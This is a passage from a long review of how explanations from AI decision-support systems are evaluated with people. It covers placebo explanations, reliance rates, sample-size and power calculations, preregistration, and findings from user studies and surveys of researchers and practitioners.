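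Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations in a meal-planning app. Ten users were told that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Another 10 saw a real explanation of how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calories, and 10 more saw no explanation. The placebo and real explanation groups gave similar trust ratings, mostly higher than those from the group with no explanation.

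Their choices were similar too. The app recommended a salad for someone who, according to the instructions, disliked salad. Four of the 10 people who got placebo explanations followed this recommendation, as did four of the 10 who got real explanations and none of the 10 who got no explanation. The groups were very small, and all the participants had a background in IT. But in a study without the placebo group, the higher trust would have looked like a benefit of explaining the calculation.

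Placebos can also reveal a flaw in the task. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict rental prices and asked which model was more accurate. Some people saw a placebo, bar charts of random importance scores. On one version of the data, the placebo group was right 60.2% of the time, although guessing should give 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which gave the right answer in 6 of the 10 examples. People who saw SHAP charts were right 69.5% of the time, which is 19.5 points better than guessing but 9.3 points better than the placebo.

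A placebo explanation can use random scores or a sentence that carries no information. Random scores are false information, so a real explanation might do better only because the scores mislead people. An empty sentence doesn't mislead people, but it is usually shorter and plainer than a real explanation, and people may spend less time on it. For the loan study, a suitable placebo might read: "The model compared the details in this application with its lending criteria and found that the risk was above the limit." The tester should give it the same layout and about the same length as the real explanation, and check that it contains only what the officer could already infer.

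Placebo explanations, which are plausible but don't reflect how the AI works, do not always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost at Eurovision, and gave some of them placebo explanations. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people given no explanation. Testers therefore have to measure the placebo effect in each study rather than subtract a standard amount. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also argues that studies need a better baseline than no explanation, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied.

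### Measuring decisions separately from opinions

Stumpf and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance, which is the act of following a recommendation or handing over part of the task. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct recommendations and override wrong ones, so a tester needs two rates:

- Correct acceptance = correct recommendations followed / all correct recommendations
- Correct override = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations

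Two explanations can lead to similar overall accuracy even when people override wrong recommendations much more often with one than with the other. In the study of meals, people shown the ingredients list accepted 81% of correct recommendations and overrode 48% of wrong ones. People shown similar meals accepted 78% of correct recommendations and overrode 63% of wrong ones. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, overall accuracy was about 73% with ingredients and 74% with similar meals. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same rates would have given 64.5% and 70.5%. This difference matters to a bank that expects its model to get worse in a recession.

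The study has to include enough wrong recommendations to measure how often participants override them. Stumpf and colleagues suggest about 3 in a set of 20, because people who see many errors soon stop trusting the system. That proportion is realistic, but it makes the override rate hard to measure because each participant judges only about three wrong recommendations.

Researchers can observe reliance by having people decide first, showing them the AI's recommendation, and recording how often they switch when it differs from their decision. This procedure can change the behaviour it measures. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made their best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A bank should use the two-step procedure only if its officers will also decide first in their actual work. Researchers can also let people bet points on the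 AI's answers or choose which cases to hand over to it.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction do not measure success, because the people who judged the meals preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching errors. Ratings are still worth collecting, since officers may ignore a tool they dislike. Ratings can also expose overconfidence if, as Stumpf and colleagues recommend, the study asks people how well they understand the system and then tests their understanding. However, Baer and colleagues note that nobody has properly validated one widely used scale for satisfaction with explanations, and *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) calls for validated questionnaires.

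The right measures also depend on how the explanation will be used. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes contexts such as debugging a model, supporting a decision and assessing what a system can do. An engineer debugging a model may insist on faithfulness, while someone making a quick decision may accept a less faithful explanation if it is short. Liao and colleagues add that forward simulation does not test whether people know when the AI is likely to be wrong, which decision-makers need to know. They suggest asking people directly whether a given prediction is uncertain.

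When explanations are meant to help improve a model, Stumpf and colleagues would have experts correct the model's mistakes with and without explanations, then retrain it on each set of corrections and compare the results. For an audit, they would measure whether the auditor understands the system, whether the explanations are faithful and stable, and how many cases the explanations cover, but not joint performance or reliance, which they consider irrelevant. They also list the auditor's trust in the system, which is a strange goal because an auditor who has found a serious fault should trust the system less.

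### How many people the study needs

A study that is too small will often miss a real benefit. Peters and Carman describe the usual conventions, which are a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions in two conditions, the number of independent judgements needed in each is

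n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Suppose officers make 70% of decisions correctly without the explanation, and the bank would buy the tool if it raised this to 75%. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

For a rise to 80%, n is only about 290. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed, so before recruiting anyone, the bank should decide what size of improvement is worth paying for.

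These numbers are for independent judgements, as if a different person made each one. In practice, each person judges many files, and a careful person does well on most of them. If each person judges m files and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person, then

People per condition = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If each person reviews 20 files and the correlation is 0.1, the bank needs 1,250 × 2.9 / 20, or about 181 people per condition. To detect the rise to 80%, it needs about 42 per condition. Detecting the smaller difference would take 724 people across all four conditions. At the rate Baer and colleagues paid, that would cost about £2,200, which most companies can afford. If the participants were loan officers who spent ten minutes on each file, the study would take about 2,400 working hours.

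Even if each person judged 100 files, the bank would still need about 136 people per condition, and no number of files could bring this below 125. Having the same officers work both with and without the explanation reduces the number much more, because differences in ability between people then cancel out. About 56 officers in total, each judging 20 files per condition, would be enough to detect the rise to 75%, assuming the explanation helps everyone about equally. Half the officers should start with the explanation and half without, because someone who has seen explanations may remember what the model looks for. If that memory lasts, separate groups are safer.

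The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. The spread of scores that Baer and colleagues report implies a correlation of about 0.22 among people given fully accurate explanations and close to zero among people given the least accurate ones. In the first group, some people worked out the task while others kept guessing. At a correlation of 0.22, the bank would need about 323 people per condition instead of 181.

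Rates based on only a few files per person need even larger samples. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in correct overrides, with three wrong recommendations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the bank would need about 625 people per condition. With fewer people, it may be able to detect only larger changes in this rate, or it may have to include more wrong recommendations than officers would see at work.

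### Preregistration and analysis

Before collecting data, the tester should preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, the sample size, the main measure, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of heat map in a study of 166 people. The team's preregistration predicted that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation and do best with it, but they did best with Grad-CAM. In the published paper, the team replaced the prediction with open questions and explained in a footnote that the literature was more mixed than they had thought. Readers know about the failed prediction only because the team had registered it and disclosed the change.

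Setting exclusion rules before seeing the results makes it harder for testers to find reasons to drop inconvenient participants. Before assigning anyone to a condition, Baer and colleagues gave people a comprehension check and turned away those who failed it twice. This timing is sensible because, if the check came after assignment, a confusing explanation could drive out more people from one group than from another.

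The analysis must account for each person giving many answers. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, with a p-value of 0.02. Their test figures match the number of answers, about 2,000, not the 84 people who gave them. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.2, which is weak evidence that explanations helped. Their result on catching the AI's errors does not have this problem, because that test compared each person with themselves.

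Files differ as well as people. Dinu and colleagues used a model that gives each person an ability and each example an easiness:

Probability of a correct answer = logit⁻¹(ability of the person + easiness of the example + effects of the conditions)

In one paper's data, differences between examples were larger than almost all the effects of the conditions. So if every officer in the loan study judged the same 20 files, the result might hold only for those files. The tester should draw each officer's files at random from a larger pool.

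Finding no significant difference between two conditions does not show that they are equal. Baer and colleagues therefore added a second test to check whether the data ruled out a loss in accuracy of 10 percentage points or more. Their participants used heat maps to predict a simulated AI's decisions, and the maps overlapped by 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% with the region that determined the answer. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower with 55% overlap than with 70%, and the data ruled out a loss of 10 points. It was 6.6 points lower with 85% than with 100%, but the true difference could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only the first result supports the conclusion that the loss was small.

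If the bank compares the real explanation with three alternatives and will announce success if any comparison is positive, it should also divide the 5% risk of a false positive by three, which raises the requirement from 181 to about 241 people per condition. Alternatively, it can name one comparison in advance as decisive. The comparison with the placebo is usually the best choice because it isolates the effect of the explanation's content.

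### Faults in published studies

Few published studies meet these standards. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, examined 607 papers on explainable AI that include a user study. They found that most of the studies had these faults:

- other researchers could not reproduce the study
- the paper did not discuss the study's limitations
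- the study had no baseline for comparison, or no placebo explanation
- the participants and the setting were unlike the real users and the real application.

Pičulin and colleagues want higher standards for user studies and more credit for researchers who run good ones.

Peters and Carman counted similar problems in 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. In 88.2% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size, and 88.1% of the 126 purely quantitative studies reported no power calculation. Yet 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Peters and Carman accept that a quick pilot doesn't need a power calculation, but only 5% of the papers described their work as a pilot or exploratory study.

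*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) reports that researchers tend to copy questionable study designs from one another, and that their findings are hard to compare. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) recommends standard reporting guidelines as a remedy. These would help readers recognise a weak study but would not improve the study itself.

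### Automated substitutes for participants

Automated evaluation avoids most of this work. As Kares and colleagues explain, computed scores are inexpensive and repeatable, work on large datasets and many models, and don't vary with the biases of individual participants. A company that changes its model every month could rescore its explanations each time, but could hardly recruit 724 people that often.

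A computed score can replace human participants only if it predicts how they perform, and the evidence so far is discouraging. In the comparison by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people most, but Guided Backpropagation got the best computed scores, even though it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between methods. Some of the computed scores correlated with people's performance, but often in an unexpected direction.

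Baer and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons that found no clear link between computed scores and human performance on images. Such studies are hard to interpret because the heat maps also differ in appearance and complexity, and people can often recognise the object without any map. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using maps that looked alike and differed only in accuracy, and artificial curves that nobody could classify by common sense. Accuracy mattered to people, but the drop from 70% to 55% overlap made little difference. A higher score is therefore useful to a developer only in the range where people benefit from it.

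Language models are a newer substitute for human participants. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and named simulated users as a cheaper option for future research. A language model can test whether an explanation contains information that helps predict a model's decisions, as in the experiments on counterfactual simulatability, but this doesn't show whether people would use that information. Unlike a language model, a loan officer with 40 files to finish may not read every explanation. In this respect, a study with language models resembles Buçinca and colleagues' simplified task, which failed to predict the results of the real task.

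The result can also depend on which language model replaces the participants. The explanations that Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write helped weak models but misled strong ones. A bank would have to know whether its loan officers resemble the weak models or the strong ones. It could find out by giving officers and a language model the same files, explanations and placebos, and checking whether the same explanations help both. Agreement on two or three explanations could easily be luck, but agreement on a dozen varied ones would be a good reason to let the model screen early versions of a tool.

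## What studies with people have found

Many experiments have given one group of people an AI's recommendation and another group the same recommendation with an explanation. The explanation usually improved decisions slightly or not at all. People with an AI often did better than people without one, but most of that benefit came from the recommendation itself.

### Seeing how a model works and catching its mistakes

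One way to test whether explanations help is to use a model whose explanation cannot be wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and added up the results. It used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

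People shown the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people shown the eight-feature version as a black box. On average, people in every group would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom however many bedrooms there were, so it overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The experimenters found the same result when they scaled prices down to typical American levels.

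Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out unusual flats, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw the formula in the earlier experiments.

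These results complicate Rudin's case for models that people can read, because a bank that used a few short rules could not assume its loan officers would notice when the rules went wrong. However, the participants were lay people, and such rules are easier to understand than an eight-part formula.

Professionals can overlook faults in a model even when they have tools to explain it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP plots, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model with a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.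 Four of the 11 noticed this, and only one spotted several duplicate names for federal employees. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. They were less confident in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it, and they rated it just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users did. Neither part of the research included a group without a tool, so the research shows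 that experts misread these plots, but not whether they would have found fewer problems without them.

### Teams of people and AI

Several early experiments reported that explanations made people much more accurate. In most of them the AI was far better at the task than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to accept its answers would have raised their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in earlier work on loan defaults, house prices and several other tasks, where explanations made people more accurate but still less accurate than the AI alone.

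Bansal and colleagues tested tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people in each condition completed the task. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for high accuracy. On the reviews, they could not earn the bonus by copying the AI.

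Teams of a person and an AI outperformed either one alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer with its confidence score were right 89% of the time. People who also saw LIME highlights of the words behind the answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, seeing the AI's answer and confidence score improved accuracy, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain.

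On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of accuracy by also showing the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

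Even highlights chosen by a human expert did not make people significantly more accurate in a test with beer reviews. However, 70% of the people who saw those highlights found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence score.

### Fraud analysts doing their own job

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, whose mistakes cost their employer money. They used real orders from a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves most low-risk orders, declines those with a score above 617, and sends those in between to analysts. An analyst can approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

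Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this work because it treats a $10 order like a $1,000 one, and an angry customer like a successful thief. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the costs they assumed after consulting the analysts, it comes to

Regret = (0.8 × value of honest orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest orders)

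Approving an honest order counts for four times its value because the customer is expected to spend another three times that amount in future. Declining an honest order costs 0.8 times its value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), since half of these customers pay another way and a tenth leave for good. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value because the retailer loses the goods, repays the cardholder and attracts more fraud.

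Suppose 100 orders of $100 each include 15 frauds, roughly the real proportion. An analyst who approves 8 of the frauds and declines 10 honest orders loses $2,400 on the frauds and $800 on the honest orders, or 9.4% of a possible $34,000. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than in any condition of the experiment, but would lose 13.2% of the revenue.

The analysts reviewed 500 past orders in each of seven conditions. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter are both attribution tools for models built from decision trees. Two placebo conditions showed randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

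| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
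| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score saved the analysts almost half a minute per order. None of the explanations significantly reduced the revenue lost or improved accuracy, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds. With real explanations, but not with placebos, the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone. They could apparently tell real explanations from nonsense, but they made similar decisions with both.

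In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues had run a similar study with the same retailer and the same three analysts, and concluded that explanations improved accuracy. They chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, instead of 15%. Analysts could not escalate a doubtful order, each condition had only 200 or 300 orders, and the study used no placebos. It also measured accuracy without considering the value of each order. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that such choices made the explanations look useful. The accuracy measure can't be the whole reason, because the later study found no significant gain in ordinary accuracy either. The studies differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which differences mattered, or whether the earlier gain was partly luck.

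The later study has limits too. Each condition included only about 75 frauds, so a 10-point difference in the share caught could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a real benefit of that size. All three analysts also went through the conditions in the same order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so part of the slowdown with TreeSHAP may reflect its novelty. Unlike in their normal work, the analysts received no feedback on their decisions.

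In a well-known medical study, five anaesthetists judged from records of past operations whether a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall too low. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations (AUC 0.78) than unaided (0.66), though the model alone scored 0.81. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the study didn't test the anaesthetists with the model's predictions alone, so it can't show that the explanations helped.

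### Explaining the model or helping with the task

A related research group studied a task in which the AI's advice is often poor. Organisers of scientific conferences match papers with reviewers using software that scores how similar a paper is to each reviewer's past work. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler version of this task, in which 271 people had three minutes to decide which of three news articles a summary described. Each article came with a similarity score. On the 12 hard questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in details, and the right article had the highest score only a third of the time.

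| What people saw besides the scores | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| SHAP highlights of words that affected the score | 35.2% |
| Highlights of the three sentences that best sum up the article | 36.7% |
| Highlights of sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

The SHAP highlights explained a score that was no better than a guess, and they often left out the detail that would have answered the question. The highlights in the last row marked the parts of each article that a reader needed to check against the summary, regardless of the score. People who used them also answered about 9 seconds faster than people with no highlights. Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights helped, including those whose accuracy fell.

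The comparison somewhat favours the winning method, which Kim and colleagues designed for this task. They had also edited each summary to include a detail found only in the right article, and a tool that matches sentences, as this one does, is good at finding such details. The tool also doesn't explain the model. The experiment therefore shows that a tool built for the task can help where SHAP hurts, but not that an explanation built for the task would.

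### Averages over many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people did classification tasks, such as telling genuine reviews from fake ones. To make results comparable across tasks, the difference between two groups is divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. People with an AI and its explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the AI without explanations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 there would be roughly half a percentage point.

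Even this may be too high, because weaker experiments reported larger gains. Haag rated each experiment for its risk of bias, which is greater if, for example, the researchers dropped many participants or didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. The average gain from explanations was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. The gains from attribution, counterfactual and example-based explanations did not differ significantly.

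Explanations could still help in particular settings, despite Haag's average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, propose that people need feedback to benefit from explanations, because otherwise they can't learn when the AI's reasons are reliable. They reanalysed 74 studies that compared human-AI teams with whichever member was better alone. Only 10 of the studies had conditions in which people learned the right answers. When people got explanations without this feedback, the team did 0.31 standard deviations worse than its better member. When they got both, the team did 0.30 better, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

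The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, so the tasks with feedback may have suited teamwork better. A team may also beat its better member because of the AI's answers alone, without any help from the explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still had no measurable benefit beyond that of showing the confidence score. Loan officers would also be slow to benefit from feedback, because a borrower may take years to default.

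Researchers also measure outcomes other than accuracy. Rong and colleagues found in their review that explanations generally made people feel they understood a system better, but results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding. The effects on trust were also mixed.

### When explanations increase reliance on wrong advice

An explanation can make people follow wrong advice more often and still raise their average accuracy. For yes-or-no decisions,

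Change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Whether an explanation improves people's decisions can depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 2 percentage points and of wrong advice by 8. If the AI is right 84% of the time, the accuracy of people's decisions rises by 0.4 points. If it is right 70% of the time, their accuracy falls by 1 point. A bank that tested this explanation while its model was performing well would approve it, but the explanation would reduce accuracy when the model got worse. Even while average accuracy is rising, the extra errors could cost the bank more than it gains if most of them are large loans to people who can't repay.

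Researchers have not found a format that reliably avoids the problem. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of meal photographs, seeing similar examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports the opposite result from a stock-trading experiment, in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often with example-based explanations than with explanations based on features or rules. A format that works for one task may fail for another, so a company has to test it on its own task.

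Explanations can also direct attention to the wrong things. Haag cites an investment experiment in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information, sometimes making their decisions worse. Haag also cites a medical imaging task in which people did better and reported less mental effort when told why the AI gave its answer than when given a more demanding explanation of how the model worked in general. This resembles Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that a full formula can distract people from an obvious oddity.

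Explanations by language models add a further risk, because a model can generate a fluent argument for almost any answer. In a study that gives some idea of the effect, Bansal and colleagues wrote a short argument for each possible answer to logic questions, including the wrong answers. People who read the argument for the AI's choice did worse when that choice was wrong. Palod and colleagues tested arguments written by a language model, but their experiment was too small to settle whether these have the same effect.

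### When explanations help

An explanation is more likely to help if the person can check it quickly. A loan officer who reads "missed a payment on 3 March" can look up the account and see within a minute whether it is true, but "Payment history: 17 points" gives the officer nothing to look up. The highlights that did best in Kim and colleagues' experiment worked by making checking quick, because they put the relevant sentence in front of the reader. The similar meals in Buçinca and colleagues' study may have worked the same way, because people could see for themselves whether the meals were similar. Neither experiment varied how quickly people could check the explanation while holding everything else constant, so this is a reasonable reading of the results rather than an established cause.

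Explanations may also help when the person knows something the model doesn't. Explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong about book reviews, but not when it was wrong about beer reviews or logic questions. Most people could judge those book reviews correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes. A loan officer who knows that a local employer has just closed could see from an explanation that a model is giving too much weight to an applicant's years in the same job.

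For the same reason, an explanation that repeats what people already know is unlikely to help. Guo and colleagues suggest running a pilot without explanations to find out which information people fail to use, and then choosing explanations that supply it. Before buying a tool, a bank would therefore record which planted errors its officers miss.

### How far the negative results reach

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) conclude that existing explanation methods are "not useful for decision-making". They base this on the fraud and matching experiments, which they helped to run. That evidence is too narrow for such a broad statement, because one experiment had three analysts and the other used a simplified task with an AI that was often wrong. Haag's average, which draws on thousands of people, is slightly above zero.

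The evidence does support the more limited claim that general-purpose explanations rarely make people much more accurate when they can already see the AI's recommendation. Haag's interval makes a large average benefit unlikely, and the estimates from well-run experiments are the closest to zero. The claim is best supported for classification tasks and for sessions too short for people to learn much about the AI, which are the conditions researchers have tested most.

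It is less certain how much of the failure is due to the explanations. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and others that many experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the right answer, so even a perfect reasoner could not do well, whatever the explanation.

Chen and Talwalkar describe a way to detect this problem before recruiting anyone. A tester trains a program to make the decision from exactly what a participant would see, first without the explanation and then with it. If the program does no better with the explanation, the explanation probably contains no extra information about the right answer. They tried this with the fraud-detection company Feedzai on the fraud task, and the results agreed with those of the analysts' experiment. However, the test would not detect an explanation that helps only by drawing attention to something already on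 the screen.

The negative results also don't cover uses other than deciding individual cases, such as debugging, where engineers can tolerate some wrong hints. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed most of the planted problems but found some. Finding out whether the plots helped would require comparing them with a group that had no tool. The decision experiments did not test whether explanations make refused applicants more likely to spot mistakes in the bank's records.

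## What companies test and why they stop there

Few papers about explanation methods include an experiment with people, and few practitioners run one. Most checks take less work. A developer looks at some explanations, considers whether an expert would agree with them, and perhaps computes a score.

### How often researchers test explanations

Three reviews have counted the tests in published research. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, classified papers that introduced new methods. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a far larger collection. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about recent conference papers. The three figures for studies with people are far apart:

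| Review | Papers covered | How it identified a study with people | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from 12 leading conferences, 2014–2020 | Reviewers classified each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 about explanation, from three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2025 | A language model answered a yes-or-no question about each paper | 11% |
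| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in Scopus, a large database of research | A search of titles and abstracts, then a reading of the 253 matches | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues counted a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback". They didn't include the word "study", so they could have missed an abstract that mentions "a user study with 200 participants". Pičulin and colleagues' review of user studies covered 607 papers, almost five times the 128 that this search found. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%. They argue that even if they missed nine papers in ten, the true share would be only 7%. That claim is safer than the 0.7%, and it would still mean that researchers in the field rarely test their methods on people.

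The other two reviews probably differ because they cover different conferences. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference, 19% and 20% had user studies, close to the 22% for 2014–2020. Nauta and colleagues found that the share stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, while the share of papers with only anecdotes fell. The 11% is also uncertain because the language model disagreed with human readers on 3 of 25 spot checks. That 12% error rate is about as large as the 11% itself, though user studies are easier to recognise than most of what the model had to look for.

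Computed scores are more common than studies with people. In their review, Nauta and colleagues found that 58% of papers measured some property of the explanations and 33% offered only anecdotes, such as a few examples that looked convincing. One of the two most commonly measured properties was coherence with what people already believe, which is a test of plausibility. Most of the papers that measured anything covered only one or two of the 12 properties that Nauta and colleagues consider important.

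In the newer set of papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The language model recorded these claims without judging the quality of the tests, so a test on which random scores can rank first counts as much as a sound one. The share of papers with a convincing test must therefore be lower than 56%.

Many of the studies with people are weak too. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as having a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots, and several had only two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or compared the new method with an alternative full of grammatical errors. Among the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 23% of the user studies involved experts in the field, which is roughly 16 papers, or about 5% of the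 total.

Not every paper needs human participants. For example, a computer can check whether a new way to calculate Shapley values is faster and gives the right numbers. Suh and colleagues also accept an exception for scientists who use explanations to discover how a natural system works, because experts can check the discovery directly. They are more critical of papers that treat a method as understandable because it produces short sentences or because experts helped design it. They cite earlier work in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood explanations they had helped create.

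### What practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had established that the explanations in a recent project were correct. People could give several answers:

| How they evaluated correctness | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
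| Used a quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Did not evaluate, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 | 14.7% |
| Did not evaluate, and were unsure | 3 | 8.8% |

Eight respondents (23.5%) had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, does not test faithfulness either. A lending expert, for example, knows about lending but not how the bank's model works internally. Respondents had also chosen their methods mainly for convenience. Of the respondents, 52.9% chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% partly because it was popular. Only 29.4% said that rigorous research supported it.

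The 23.5% comes from a sample of only 34 people. Even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true figure anywhere between about 12% and 40%, and this one was not random. It may include too many enthusiasts, who might test more or less than others. The survey is also weak evidence about companies, because 24 of the respondents worked at universities and only six in industry.

Interviews give a closer view of industry, although the broadest set is old. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used such tools. The main users were engineers who wanted to debug the models they had built. The people whom the models judged hardly ever saw an explanation. *Machine Learning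 Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which reports on a workshop of researchers, policymakers and companies, describes the same situation.

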